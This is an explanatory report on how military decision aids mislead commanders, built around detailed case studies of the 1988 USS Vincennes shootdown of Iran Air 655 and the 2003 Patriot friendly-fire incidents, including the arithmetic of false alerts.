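# Military decision aids and the risk of catastrophe: how automated advice misleads commanders

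## How can a tool that only gives advice contribute to a disaster?

A military decision aid, or decision-support system, is a computer system that sorts data, identifies objects, raises alerts or proposes actions, but leaves the decision to a person. Such systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early ones relied on complex decision trees. Armed forces now use them to warn of missile attack, tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, draw up target lists and compare plans. Officers are free to ignore the advice, yet decision aids have been involved in the destruction of an airliner, the loss of friendly aircraft and several false alarms of nuclear attack.

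### From radar to missile

The air defence of a warship is one example. US Navy cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis, a system that connects a powerful radar to the ship's displays and weapons. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) describes the steps from a first radar return to a launch.

In the first step, detection, the radar produces a stream of measurements, each with some error, while other receivers pick up the radio emissions of approaching aircraft. In the scenario in a US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, the equipment compares an emission with a stored library almost instantly and puts a symbol on a screen. No human lookout could match that range or speed. But the symbol may not show how faint the signal was or how close the second-best match came.

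Software then groups the measurements into tracks, ideally one for each object in the sky. A track holds everything the system has on that object, including its position, speed, type, and whether it is friend or foe. To build a track, the software has to decide which measurements belong together and how much to smooth them. Heavier smoothing filters out more noise but makes the track worse at following a sudden turn. The software also adds data from other ships to the same picture, and these data have their own delays and biases. Everyone who uses the data after this point works from the tracks, so they cannot easily notice when the software has merged two aircraft into one or attached a measurement to the wrong object.

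Sailors next identify the track. They can do this by hand, using the object's position, speed, emissions and reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. They can also switch on preset rules that automatically label tracks friend, unknown or hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists another Aegis rule, which removes from the display any track that fits the criteria for clutter, such as weather. If the rule removes a track by mistake, operators can't question the error because they can't see the track.

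The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the displays aboard the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner. The captain's large screen could show an aircraft as a symbol with a line for course and speed and a tag of 24 characters, but it could not show altitude in real time. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, the captain had to turn to another display or ask someone.

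One Aegis setting identifies threatening tracks and notifies the crew to engage them by hand. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, has a similar mode that also ranks the threats. The crew gets the ranking in seconds, but a ranking alone doesn't show how narrowly a track crossed the threshold for being classed as a threat, or what would have reversed that classification.

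Then an officer approves or refuses, often after hearing a spoken summary from someone who has read a display. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in endorsing the 1988 investigation that nobody can double-check every piece of data in combat and that commanders must rely on their subordinates. Crowe was defending the captain, but his remark also describes how advice reaches an officer. The officer relies on an adviser, who relies on a screen that shows only the information left after the earlier steps.

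Releasing a weapon is quick because software has already worked out when to launch and where the missile should meet its target. The missiles from the Vincennes hit 38 seconds after the firing key was turned.

Targeting on land usually allows more time, but it compresses information in much the same way. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case where software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, using only the aircraft already nearby, and the software returns a plan with a revised estimate and a munition with a larger blast radius. The aid is well designed and shows this trade-off, but it doesn't show anything that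 was left off the list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such tools shape the decision before a person is involved.

### What the terms mean

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides the work of decision aids into describing, predicting and recommending. A decision aid describes when it flags a vehicle in a drone image, predicts when it forecasts enemy troop movements, and recommends when it proposes a target.

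An AI decision aid is one built on machine learning, including the language models behind chatbots. The Maven Smart System, for example, which US forces have used in the war with Iran, applies machine learning to images and other data to help staff identify targets. Such aids can be harder to check than older programs. An engineer can usually find the rule that made an older program label a track hostile, but there may be no such rule in a learned model. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a learned model's failures can be hard to predict, barely perceptible, or both.

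A non-agentic tool gives an output when someone asks or when an event triggers it, without pursuing goals of its own or acting in the world. One example is a receiver that lights a lamp when it detects a known missile radar. A false identification by a decision aid leads to a strike only if someone believes it and acts on it, while an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action, can strike because of its own false identification. Patriot can operate as either, since it has a mode in which it fires without waiting for an operator.

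"Human in the loop" means the system cannot use force until a person approves. For example, a Patriot operator is in the loop if they must confirm each engagement before the missile launches.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a missile crew fires on an allied jet because the console labels it an enemy missile. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when a watch officer dismisses an odd radar return.

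Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is correct, or more reliable than one's own judgment. A commander who believes software can't understand a battlefield, for example, might dismiss an accurate warning about civilians in a building. In experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, researchers found aversion where many people had expected automation bias (abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

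A recommendation is opaque when the user cannot inspect its sources, reasoning or uncertainty in the time available. If an officer has two minutes to agree to a list that ranks a warehouse first with a score of 0.9, the recommendation is opaque even if the full record is stored on a server, because the officer has no time to examine it.

### Four ways advice can do harm

An advisory tool can contribute to a disaster most simply by giving wrong advice that people follow. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft, and three airmen died. Kahn and colleagues recount that a human operator had confirmed the engagement in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents.

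People can also misread or reject correct information. The official investigation into the loss of the Iranian airliner found that the sensor data was accurate, but the crew drew the wrong conclusion from it. Writers often overstate this case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this output. The investigation does not support that account, and Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

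A third danger is that users may take the absence of an alert as clearance, even though the tool may have had no data, or a filter may have removed it. Suppose a targeting program marks schools and hospitals from a map several years old. An unmarked building looks safe to strike, and staff see nothing that prompts them to check further. Such errors are probably harder to find afterwards than false alarms, because a missing alert leaves investigators little to trace.

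Finally, a tool can contribute to a disaster by speeding up the work until people stop checking it, even if the tool is as accurate as the people it replaces. A staff that approves ten times as many targets at the same error rate also makes ten times as many mistakes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that with Maven a team of 20 accomplished what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Much of the eliminated labour was presumably routine, but some of it must have been reading files, and people who read files sometimes notice that one is out of date.

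Speed can also leave more time for careful decisions. Crowe observed that the long range of the Aegis radar gives operators more time to gather data and reach a considered judgment, though much of that advantage disappears close to an enemy airfield. A staff that saves six hours on paperwork could use one of them for verification, if its commanders choose to.

### Why a final approval is not enough

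Officials often answer these worries by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Cooper added that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or even days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but human control is less reassuring when the process takes only seconds.

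The case for having an officer give final approval rests on arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that software mislabels one aircraft in 100 and an officer catches nine in ten of those errors. Then only one aircraft in 1,000 stays mislabelled. But an officer who has no information besides the label catches none of the errors, and the rate stays at one in 100. The same problem arises in missile defence. Bath shows that several layers of weapons multiply a ship's protection if the layers fail independently of one another, and gives this as a reason to use a different technology in each. Likewise, an officer's approval adds protection only if the officer can check the label against a second sensor or source that does not fail in the same ways as the first.

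A good record can make people check a tool's advice less carefully. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people tend to make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with an erratic one. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that oversight of military AI often satisfies the human-in-the-loop requirement on paper while incentives, opacity and resistance to accountability undermine it in practice. US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover tools that only advise.

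More human control is not always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The comparison is limited because a catapult launch is a narrow problem that engineers can test thousands of times, whereas an unknown aircraft near a battle is rarely like the last one, and its crew may be trying to deceive. Still, the example shows that a person's presence is not a safeguard in itself.

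Kahn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem mainly to human error, unless an organisation's own procedures direct operators to carry out recommendations without thinking. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the risk may come from a design choice. The Vincennes accident involved both, because a screen was designed without altitude and the crew failed to check the console that showed it. This suggests that classifying accidents as one or the other is not very useful. Blanchard and Bruun's practical test, which is to ask whether the user can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output, is better.

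### Local and escalating disasters

Bad advice can cause a disaster that stays local, however large, when the harm is limited to what one side's weapons do. About 290 people died aboard the Iranian airliner, but their deaths did not start a wider war. The 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab also killed people at one place, during a war already under way. The part software played in that strike remains in dispute.

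For a first error to escalate into further violence, the other side has to notice the resulting act or the preparations for it, take them as deliberate, and respond in a way that provokes a further response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this can happen without any AI deciding to start a conflict, through a combination of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. In the most extreme case, a government that believed a false warning of nuclear attack might launch real missiles in reply.

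Nearly all the known cases are either local disasters or near misses, such as the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, when people doubted the warning in time. No known war began with a computer's mistaken recommendation. This is some evidence that the later steps from bad advice to war are hard to complete, but there are too few near misses to tell how hard. Most of them also involved older machines and staffs who had more time to question the output than a modern targeting cell may have.

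## Why did the USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner?

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All of the roughly 290 people aboard died. The ship's captain, William Rogers, believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack.

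Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. His team had the magnetic tapes on which Aegis had recorded the ship's tracks and most of the buttons its operators pressed. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily inside its airway from take-off until the missiles hit. They don't show what Rogers and his two senior advisers had on their displays, so the investigators had to rely on testimony for that.

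### A fight already under way

At about 0330 Greenwich time, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian Revolutionary Guard boats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. The Vincennes sent its helicopter to look, and at about 0615 the helicopter's crew reported that one of the boats had fired on them. Both warships headed for the boats at high speed. When some of the boats turned towards them, Rogers got permission to shoot, and the ships opened fire at 0643, four minutes before Flight 655 took off.

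At 0650 a round jammed in the Vincennes's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, where the crew directed the fighting.

The crew also expected a threat from the air. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. An Iranian P-3 patrol plane was flying about 64 miles to the west, where it could have guided an attacker. Its crew answered a challenge at 0648 and promised to stay clear, but Rogers's air-defence adviser still saw the plane as a sign of an attack.

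| Greenwich time | Airliner's range (nautical miles) and altitude | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The ship's computer adopts another ship's number for the track |
| 0649 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew broadcasts its first warning |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14; a gun jams |
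| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-defence adviser tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; the commander agrees but wants a warning first |
| 0652 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 0653 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | A petty officer begins to report a descent |
| 0654 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key; the missiles hit at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away |

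### How the airliner became an F-14

The airliner looked suspicious from the first minute of tracking because a standing order required crews to label every aircraft taking off from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, had the order corrected after the shootdown.

The F-14 label came from a mistake with IFF. Transponders reply to IFF queries in several modes. Mode II is military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, with the code 6760, for the whole flight. The identification supervisor could see replies in two places. His console listed the replies that Aegis had matched to a track. A separate unit, the remote control indicator, showed replies from the area the operator had last pointed it at.

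The supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol followed the aircraft, but operators had to move the indicator's search area by hand, so the indicator kept picking up replies from around the airfield. It showed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. That reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals well beyond their usual range. At 0650 the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit.

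Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had sent the reply. The crew linked it to the airliner; the tapes show that Aegis never did. A sailor then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, and others passed the label by radio to the task force commander and nearby ships. The tag did not show that it rested on one momentary reply seen on a different device. Several of the crew also thought they had heard an F-14 report from the ship's signals-intelligence room. Fogarty judged that the room had probably raised the first alarm, but its staff denied this.

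The crew could have corrected the label by using a list of commercial flights. Commanders had first sent out the list on 28 June, and it showed Flight 655 leaving at 0620 on Tuesdays and Sundays. That day was a Sunday, but the flight left 27 minutes late. The identification supervisor looked at the list when the track appeared. According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident (Cox, 2018), the officer coordinating air defence also had a sailor check the schedule and was told there was no such flight. Cox attributes the mistake partly to the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the delay. At 0651 an officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

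The crew also broadcast warnings. Fogarty counted five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, while Cox counts seven and three. The task force's briefing for arriving ships had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The crew's messages on the international frequency addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course, speed and altitude, and Fogarty concluded that pilots could not easily tell whom such a message was for. He thought the airliner's pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the frequency. Rogers took their silence as a sign of hostility.

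The warnings are also good evidence that the crew could see figures showing a climb. The operators in the combat information center who broadcast them gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and they were still reading out rising figures as late as 0652.

### The report of a descent

A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, kept the ship's leaders informed about aircraft over a voice circuit. Fogarty found that the range and altitude reaching Rogers were correct until 0653:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Rogers turned the firing key 20 seconds after that. In those 20 seconds, the petty officer began to report, wrongly, that the aircraft was losing altitude. Crist put the false reports somewhat earlier, within the last minute and 40 seconds. The air-defence adviser passed them to Rogers without checking them because, he later said,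 he "had no reason to doubt them."

Part of the problem was the character read-out, a small text display that showed a track's altitude along with its number, course, speed, range and IFF replies. It gave only the current altitude, so to see a trend, an operator had to remember one figure and compare it with the next while the ship was manoeuvring and firing. Admiral Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. But one glance at the read-out would still have shown around 12,000 feet, far above the 7,800 that several of the crew later remembered.

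Fogarty considered that the petty officer might have called out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners mistook the numbers for altitudes. The petty officer might also have swapped range and altitude himself. The investigators could explain one figure, 7,800 feet, which an air controller had remembered. It was the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the tapes and the testimony disagreed sharply. The investigation's psychological explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening may unconsciously reject or distort data that do not fit. On this account, the petty officer became convinced that an F-14 was attacking and distorted the evidence to match. He thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak and inexperienced, so he used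 every opening on the circuit to keep the leaders informed, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

Scenario fulfilment explains why the error was to report a descent, since a random misreading could just as easily have exaggerated the climb. But the specialists reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed, and they could offer a plausible mechanism, not proof. Crowe wrote that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports of a descent with the recorded data. Three other men on watch supported the petty officer, though they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

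### One track number, two aircraft

There is another possible source for the descent. The Vincennes exchanged tracks with other ships over a data link. When two ships report the same aircraft, their computers have to recognise the match and settle on one number. The tapes show these steps:

1. At 0647 the Vincennes reported the airliner as track 4474.
2. At 0648 the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as track 4131. The Vincennes's computer correctly matched the two reports, kept 4131 for the airliner and sent a message dropping 4474.
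3. At 0651 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast.

According to Cox, Rogers was still using the old number when he asked about 4474, and someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the US Navy jet that now had the number and was descending to its carrier. The airliner, now numbered 4131, was climbing at about 380 knots. No computer had malfunctioned, but a person still using the airliner's old number could ask a sensible question and receive accurate data about a different aircraft.

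The 1988 report does not include that exchange. Its timeline confirms that track number 4474 was assigned to two aircraft in turn but does not record Rogers asking about it. Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred, reasoning that two aircraft never shared the number 4131. That does not rule out confusion over 4474. Cox wrote 30 years later and lists both the investigation and a 2012 history among his sources.

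One detail in the tapes supports Cox. At 0652 a fire-control operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474, which was moving at 448 knots, for five seconds. The airliner's recorded speed was never much above 385 knots, yet two of the crew later remembered speeds of 445 and 450, and the ship's message after the action gave 445. This suggests that data on the wrong aircraft reached some of the crew. It doesn't show that Rogers asked for that data or that it influenced his decision.

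### The USS Sides

The Sides followed the airliner on its own radar. Cox writes that its captain, Commander David Carlson, ordered radio warnings and then had a missile radar pointed at the aircraft, because a fighter with a warning receiver would probably react. The aircraft did not react. Carlson saw a gradual climb and no emissions typical of an F-14, and judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. But he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had, so he did not share his assessment.

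The 1988 report is less definite. It records that Carlson judged the track a "non-threat", partly because of how far from his ship it would pass, and then turned his attention to the P-3. Two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight and telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. A third witness described yelling about commercial aircraft in the Sides's combat information center. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the pieces "fell into place" for Carlson as the wreckage came down. It is therefore uncertain how sure he was that the aircraft was an airliner before the Vincennes fired.

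Even a tentative doubt from Carlson would have been useful to Rogers, because the Sides had its own radar and a crew who had not seen the stray Mode II reply, so it could have checked the identification independently. The data link carried the aircraft's position and altitude between the ships, but not Carlson's doubts about what it was. Rogers had also received tactical command of the Sides at 0651, which may have made Carlson less inclined to contradict him.

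### Trust in the machine, or neglect of it?

Aegis supplied accurate data, and crew members added the F-14 label. A common account, that the crew trusted a machine that had misidentified the aircraft, is therefore wrong about Aegis. It is partly right about the remote control indicator, because the supervisor treated a stray reply as if it belonged to the track he had selected.

Trust in Aegis did harm outside the ship. Carlson deferred to its radar, and Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons the task force commander agreed to the engagement. That commander had no usable real-time data link, so he could not check the reports from the Vincennes. The reputation of Aegis thus made the aircraft's label more credible, even though Aegis had not produced it.

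Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate the opposite danger, algorithm aversion. They are wrong that Aegis identified an airliner, but their argument has some support in the record, since Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. However, Aegis showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a Mode III code, and neither proves that an aircraft is civilian. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes.

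Most of the crew seem to have neglected the machine's output rather than rejected it out of aversion, because they did not look at it. Crist found that the air-defence adviser made no attempt to check the altitude on the console directly in front of him. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out and relied on operators whom he considered better trained to read one.

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one item would have been decisive. The aircraft was silent and closing at five or six miles a minute, and without the F-14 label it would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the standing order to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy mattered more than the IFF mistake.

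### The case against the software

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the cause to the way the military bought software years before the battle. Ding argues that the US military has usually followed a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development and testing. Operators try the product near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. As a result, displays are confusing, faults that realistic use would have revealed stay hidden, and known faults become too expensive to fix.

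Ding illustrates the argument with a Patriot battery that failed in 1991 to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists had already written a patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding counts software as having failed if it does not meet its users' needs, and investigators can miss such failures if they check only whether the software met its specification.

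Much of what happened on the Vincennes is consistent with poor equipment design contributing to the mistake. Fogarty called the performance of Aegis excellent and wrote that it "functioned as designed", but under that design the IFF search area did not follow a target as it moved. The air-defence adviser's screen showed the airway as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, even though it was still well inside the airway. In the last minute or so before launch, the officer coordinating air defence pressed the wrong button five times in response to the prompt "select weapon". Fogarty also noted that the Navy's tools for telling friend from foe were meant mainly for the open ocean, not for a narrow gulf crossed by more than 1,000 commercial flights a week.

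Other facts suggest that design was not the whole explanation. The operators who broadcast the warnings got the right altitudes from the same system. The officer who pressed the wrong buttons had qualified only through on-the-job training, so his mistakes may have been due as much to his preparation as to the console. Ding's wider evidence is three accidents and the 2021 Kabul airlift, where developers revised the software in short cycles. Four cases can show that late testing by users is dangerous, but not how often software bought in this way works safely.

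The reviewers wanted the design fixed. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the lack of an altitude display and find a way to make the IFF search area follow a selected track. Crowe asked for more work on how Aegis presents vital data to a captain. The Navy later paid for research on decisions under stress, but an Aegis cruiser still shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

### The captain's part

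Some of Rogers's fellow officers blamed him more than his equipment. Cox writes that the Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because Rogers handled it aggressively. That morning he had taken the ship 50 miles from its assigned station before a superior countermanded the move. When the helicopter reported gunfire, which Cox thinks was probably a warning burst, Rogers turned back towards the strait and chased the boats into Iranian waters. According to Cox, the admiral who approved the attack did not know the ship was in Iranian waters. The first public version of the 1988 report left out the crossing. Crowe had told a press conference that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. Film shot aboard shows the crew cheering and shouting.

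Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and found no negligence by anyone in the Navy. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Another copy of the report, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense directing that an administrative censure be withdrawn. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

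Rogers's aggressiveness explains a good deal about the conditions in which he made his decision. He pursued the boats, which put his ship in a gun battle beneath an airway, and he kept his own display on the boats while the aircraft approached. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. But aggressiveness does not explain the IFF mistake, and it fits poorly with how he handled the aircraft. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. A more cautious captain might have stayed out of the gun battle and had time to ask for the altitude again, but his crew would probably still have told him that the aircraft was an F-14.

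## Why have air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft?

On the Vincennes, people attached the wrong label to correct computer data, but in Iraq in 2003 the software itself was wrong. During the invasion, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the batteries' computers falsely reported incoming missiles. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

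### How a Patriot battery sorts what it sees

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radar signals). The classification depends mainly on how the object flies, but also on whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

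In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a coalition jet was in little danger from a Patriot system unless the system's software classified the jet as a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the invasion. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

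John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s. His paper *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software helps with the engagement, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, although the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Strictly speaking, only the semi-automatic mode is a decision aid.

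The firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, giving the crew few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Ballistic missiles can arrive so quickly that asking a higher headquarters for permission to fire is often impractical. To catch a false alert in that time, operators have to notice it, find a reason to doubt it and act on that doubt. Most of the information available to them comes from the same radar and software that raised the alert.

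### The Tornado

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) describes how a Patriot battery shot down one of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq late on 22 March 2003. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the crew of the second aircraft ran through their checks and noted that the identification friend or foe (IFF) switches were set correctly. As they began their descent, the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, killing both crew members instantly.

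The British inquiry criticised the classification criteria. They were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in service around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much tighter.

IFF should have saved the aircraft, but its transponder had probably failed. A missile doesn't answer IFF either, so the lack of a reply fitted the computer's classification. The crew's obvious way of checking that classification therefore couldn't independently confirm it.

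The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, and reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown two friendly aircraft on their way home.

The inquiry found that the crew had trained to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was coming at them, and their orders allowed them to fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The rules of engagement did not effectively protect against a wrong classification.

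### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot battery's radar targeted a US Air Force F-16. The pilot noticed and fired on the radar, but nobody died.

The public record contains far less about this incident. The Defense Science Board gives it one sentence, stating that the attacker believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The misidentification therefore happened on the aircraft's side, though it isn't clear how much was due to the jet's equipment or to the pilot's judgment. IFF was little use to the pilot because it lets a battery query an aircraft and not the other way round. A message identifying the battery's position might have prevented the attack. How far training or orders contributed is unknown.

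### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before a battery fired, so they had the batteries switch their launchers to standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, this was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type whose own seeker finds the target at the end of its flight. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker detected the F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

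Accounts differ on whether the system misclassified a real aircraft or reported a false track. The Defense Science Board and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) both describe a friendly aircraft that the system classified as a ballistic missile. A working IFF exchange might have corrected that mistake, but even a perfect transponder might not have helped if the track was false, because there was no aircraft at that position to reply.

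The order was the most direct human contribution to the shootdown. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. Commanders had used the standby arrangement to put a human decision before any launch, but it also turned a routine instruction to get ready into an instruction to fire. The director gave that instruction without realising it would cause a launch, which was a failure of communication and training as much as of the order itself.

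An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it found there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He argues that crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or roughly 4,600 for each missile. The Board rounded this ratio to 4,000 to one.

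With such a ratio, even accurate software produces mostly false alerts. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It classifies about 99.9% of flights correctly, but produces 41 false missile alerts alongside the nine real ones, so about four in five alerts are for friendly aircraft. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, assuming that the software detects all nine real missiles.

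| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False missiles | Real missiles | False share of all missile alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

US units fired in 11 engagements, and Hawley reports that two of these (18%) killed friendly forces by mistake. The software may have raised other false alarms that crews dismissed, so its error rate could have been higher.

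Counting flights is a crude way to measure the error rate, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot while others passed several. The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units, and the Board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. An error rate of one in a million would then have been enough for two or three friendly aircraft to be mistaken for missiles.

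The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random, but they probably cluster. Any battery using the same criteria may classify a jet with a dead transponder descending towards a base as a missile, so a second Patriot might repeat the first one's mistake.

The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks. If 100 missiles arrived while ten friendly aircraft were in the air, an error rate of one in 1,000 would hardly matter. In Iraq, friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, so the same software was much more dangerous to friendly pilots even though it was no less accurate.

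### Monitors without the expertise to monitor

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had got into this position. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people and watched Patriot crews train. They traced the shootdowns to decisions that the Army and its contractors had made years earlier. As engineers automated more of Patriot, the operators went from running engagements to watching a computer run them. Nobody had worked out in detail which tasks this left for the operators or whether they could perform them. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but later upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not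 include warnings about it.

Managers had meanwhile become more confident. Patriot seemed to have done well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and its units adopted a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to Hawley, the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. It also tended to give inexperienced people key posts in the control stations. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills", which taught soldiers to follow procedures quickly but gave them little practice with confusing cases.

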